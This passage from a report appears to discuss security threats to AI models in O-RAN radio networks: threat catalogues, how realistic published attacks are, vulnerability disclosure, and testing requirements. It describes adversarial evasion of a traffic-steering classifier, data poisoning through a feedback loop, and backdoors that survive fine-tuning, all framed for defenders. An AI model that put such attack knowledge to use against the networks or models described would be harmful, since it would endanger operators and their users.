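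An operator can start its list from the catalogue of threats to the whole architecture that the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security working group maintains. The group added 39 threats against AI during 2024, bringing the total to more than 160 (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2025). It drew them from OWASP's 2023 machine-learning list and a 2021 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, then sorted them with *STRIDE*, a Microsoft scheme whose six categories are spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

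O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) catalogues threats, the assets worth protecting, the possible attackers and the principles that should counter each threat. It gives each threat a severity and a likelihood, and combines the two in a matrix to set a level of risk.

The catalogue changes quickly, and went from version 5 in February 2025 to version 8 a year later. The European standards body ETSI released its edition, *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), in June 2025 but based it on version 3, so readers who rely on it are well behind. O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) also plans to update the risk ratings to reflect security controls added to the specifications since the first assessment. Both source lists for the AI threats predate operators' first trials of language-model agents, so the 39 entries probably contain little about prompt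 injection.

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, runs two catalogues that record what attackers do step by step. *ATLAS* covers all kinds of AI systems. Its entries describe techniques, the stages of an attack at which they are useful and possible defences. Separate case studies cover real incidents, including the malicious PyTorch package of 2022. *FiGHT*, which MITRE released in 2022, covers 5G networks. It also marks whether a technique is theoretical, has worked in a demonstration or has been used in a real attack, which an operator needs to know to estimate likelihood. Neither is specifically about AI in radio networks, so a team has to combine them. Ericsson recommended ATLAS in 2024, alongside the OWASP and NIST lists.

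Catalogues also miss attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Kumar (2024), in *AI/ML specific Threat Modeling in Mobile Networks*, a master's thesis written with Nokia, describes two other starting points. A team can begin with the assets and ask what would hurt the business most, or with the system's design and ask where data could go wrong. Kumar combines both with catalogues in a method for developers who are not security experts. The method covers models that predict or classify and run in a physical base station, and leaves generative models and cloud-based networks to future work.

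### How realistic the attacks are

A high score means little if nobody could carry out the attack. The 2022 threat analysis illustrates this through its own demonstration. The attacker's phone has a good connection but makes the network classify the connection as poor, so that the network wastes resources on false alarms and handovers.

The team began with one poor and one excellent signal from the model's training data and used HopSkipJump to search between them. The search found a signal that was excellent by experts' thresholds but that the model rated poor. The team worked offline with fixed data from a simulator, because the open-source software offered only an offline version of traffic steering at the time. A phone's owner would have no access to the training data, although similar measurements are easy to collect. Some inputs, such as the share of radio blocks in use, come from the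 base station, and a phone can influence them only indirectly. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that a phone could cause the model to make this error.

This is a common pattern in research on AI security. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and Besold, 2024) surveyed 271 practitioners to compare the usual assumptions with how AI is used in practice. It reports that every threat model researchers study does occur somewhere, but that research is often too generous to the attacker. The survey was about AI in general, so it can't show how common such attackers are in cellular networks.

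*A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) makes the assumptions easier to check by linking published attacks to the components and interfaces they target, in a form that engineers can search. In one entry, researchers intercepted and changed traffic on the link that carries policies between the two controllers, but only where the operator had not strictly enforced encryption. An operator that enforces it can rank this attack lower.

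Defenders of unrealistic tests usually reply that they are still useful because they show the worst that could happen. Losada and colleagues make this point about white-box tests, which are used in controlled settings to explore the upper limit of the damage an attacker can do. If even an attacker with full knowledge achieves little, the operator can safely turn to other problems.

The argument is sound only if the test uses the best possible attack, and testers rarely know that they have found it. Saini and colleagues' neural receivers, for example, looked robust until the team found a better attack. A successful attack proves that at least that much damage is possible, while a failed one proves very little.

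The actions a model can take set a more reliable upper limit on the harm an attack can do. In a simulator, engineers can replace a power-saving model with a program that always chooses the most harmful action open to it, such as switching off both extra cells at the busiest hour. No attack on the model's inputs can do more harm than this program. If fixed rules keep enough cells running for service to stay acceptable, fixing the model's weaknesses can wait. If service collapses, the operator should consider limiting what the model can do before trying to make it harder to fool.

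### Who hears about a weakness

Operators and vendors have a settled routine for ordinary software flaws. In a joint paper with AT&T, Ericsson describes how a vendor scans its product before release. If the vendor can't fix a flaw in time, it lists the flaw in the release notes, along with a repair plan and steps the operator can take in the meantime. The operator then runs its own scans, expects to find only the flaws listed in the notes, and returns any others to the vendor for a patch. The US cybersecurity agency CISA says the most critical flaws should be fixed within 30 days.

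Much of this routine depends on being able to name the flaw. A *CVE number* is a public identifier for one flaw in particular versions of a product, so that its users can check whether they are affected. CVE numbers work well for the software around a model, such as a program that runs harmful code hidden in a model file. They fit badly when the software works as designed but the model gives a wrong answer to an unusual input. Almost any neural network has such inputs, so a CVE number for this weakness would apply to nearly every model. Sanon and colleagues call the weakness an intrinsic limitation of the technology.

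| | Flaw in software | Weakness in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One input that triggers the fault | How often an attack works, how large a change it needs and what access it assumes |
| CVE number | Usually | Rarely, unless the fault is in the surrounding software |
| Repair | The same patch for every customer | New data, new training or a check on the inputs, perhaps separately for each operator |
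| Test of the repair | The input no longer triggers the fault | A new search, with attacks designed for the repaired model |

The difference in evidence also slows reporting. The developers of core-network software confirmed 83 of iFinder's 84 discoveries, since each came with a way to make the program fail. A vendor told that its model chose the wrong cell in 12% of altered cases can reasonably ask whether the alterations could ever occur. Ericsson adds that AI systems don't always give the same answer twice and that models change over time, which makes test results harder to assess.

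The O-RAN ALLIANCE runs a public programme for reporting vulnerabilities, but it covers only flaws in the specifications and in the O-RAN Software Community's prototype software. Someone who finds a weakness in a commercial xApp has to report it to the supplier. If the operator has retrained the model on its own data, the supplier may be unable to reproduce the problem, and the operator has to help fix it.

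Publishing the details of a weakness is also riskier for AI models than for ordinary software. Users of a patched program are safe from the old exploit, but an altered input that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task, even with different data or a different design. A published universal perturbation could therefore work against products from companies that never received a warning.

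### Why retraining may not be enough

Retraining a poisoned model on the same archive repeats the error. The 2022 threat analysis also describes a feedback loop in which a phone sends manipulated measurements, the model misjudges them, and the network stores both the measurements and the wrong judgements for the next round of training.

If the operator trains each new model only on the last 30 days of data, the false measurements drop out after a month, but by then the model may have applied what it learned from them to honest phones. If the next model is trained with those judgements as labels, it learns the same error even though its data contains no false measurements. An operator without a clean earlier version of the model has to get its labels from a source that the model can't influence.

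Backdoors may also survive further training, which often changes a model's weights only slightly. The watermark that Chen, Li and colleagues planted in a Wi-Fi model still worked after such training. A watermark is technically very similar to a backdoor, so an operator that fine-tunes a suspect model on clean data can't assume that the trigger is gone. Losada and colleagues conclude that defences against poisoning usually reduce its effect without removing it completely, and make the model somewhat less accurate.

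Retraining a model against evasion moves its decision boundary but doesn't remove it. Zhai and colleagues found that an attack designed for the retrained model can do more damage than the old one. Engineers should therefore search the retrained model for weaknesses from scratch. They should also rerun the old tests, because retraining can spoil decisions that used to be right. If retraining doesn't lower the failure rate enough, a fixed limit on the model's actions may be the better repair.

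### What operators and vendors have to test

The O-RAN specifications contain 14 mandatory requirements for AI, up from eight a year earlier (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026). They include protecting models against tampering, cleaning training data, preventing poisoning, adversarial training, differential privacy and distillation. Other mandatory rules apply to all O-RAN software and require vendors to sign their apps, supply a list of components, document known vulnerabilities and make sure that unexpected inputs don't disrupt the product.

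"Mandatory" here means that a product has to comply if it claims to meet the specification. The O-RAN ALLIANCE is an industry group, and its rules bind a vendor through a contract with an operator or where a regulator adopts them. Even insiders such as Ericsson and AT&T describe several of the AI rules, including differential privacy and distillation, as recommended rather than mandatory.

Naming a defence also doesn't guarantee a level of protection. Differential privacy can be strong or nearly useless depending on ε. The evidence on distillation is mixed. Losada and colleagues cite an O-RAN study in which accuracy stayed above 90% with distillation, but it barely helped against the copied-model attacks of Gajjar and colleagues. A vendor could apply every listed technique and still sell a model that is easy to fool. The alliance's published summaries give no minimum accuracy under attack.

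Testing lags behind the requirements. O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) lists new or clearer tests for protocols, interfaces, xApps as software, and the cloud platform, but describes none of them as a test of a model's decisions. The alliance is setting up a certification programme with the GSMA so that independent laboratories can check products. The first product-specific test documents, due in 2026, cover the radio unit, the distributed unit and the central management system, but not the near-real-time controller, where the xApps run.

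Most other documents are advice or background:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| O-RAN security requirements | Mandatory for products that claim to comply |
| O-RAN threat catalogue | Informative, with no requirements of its own |
| ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) | Technical report |
| 3GPP's *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022) | Draft study of user privacy and data poisoning in the radio network |
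| MITRE's ATLAS and FiGHT | Voluntary reference |

Sanon and colleagues also point to the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework for managing AI risks and the ISO 42001 standard. Only the AI Act is law. It requires high-risk systems to resist poisoned data and manipulated inputs, but a model that steers traffic or saves power would be high-risk only if it counted as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure.
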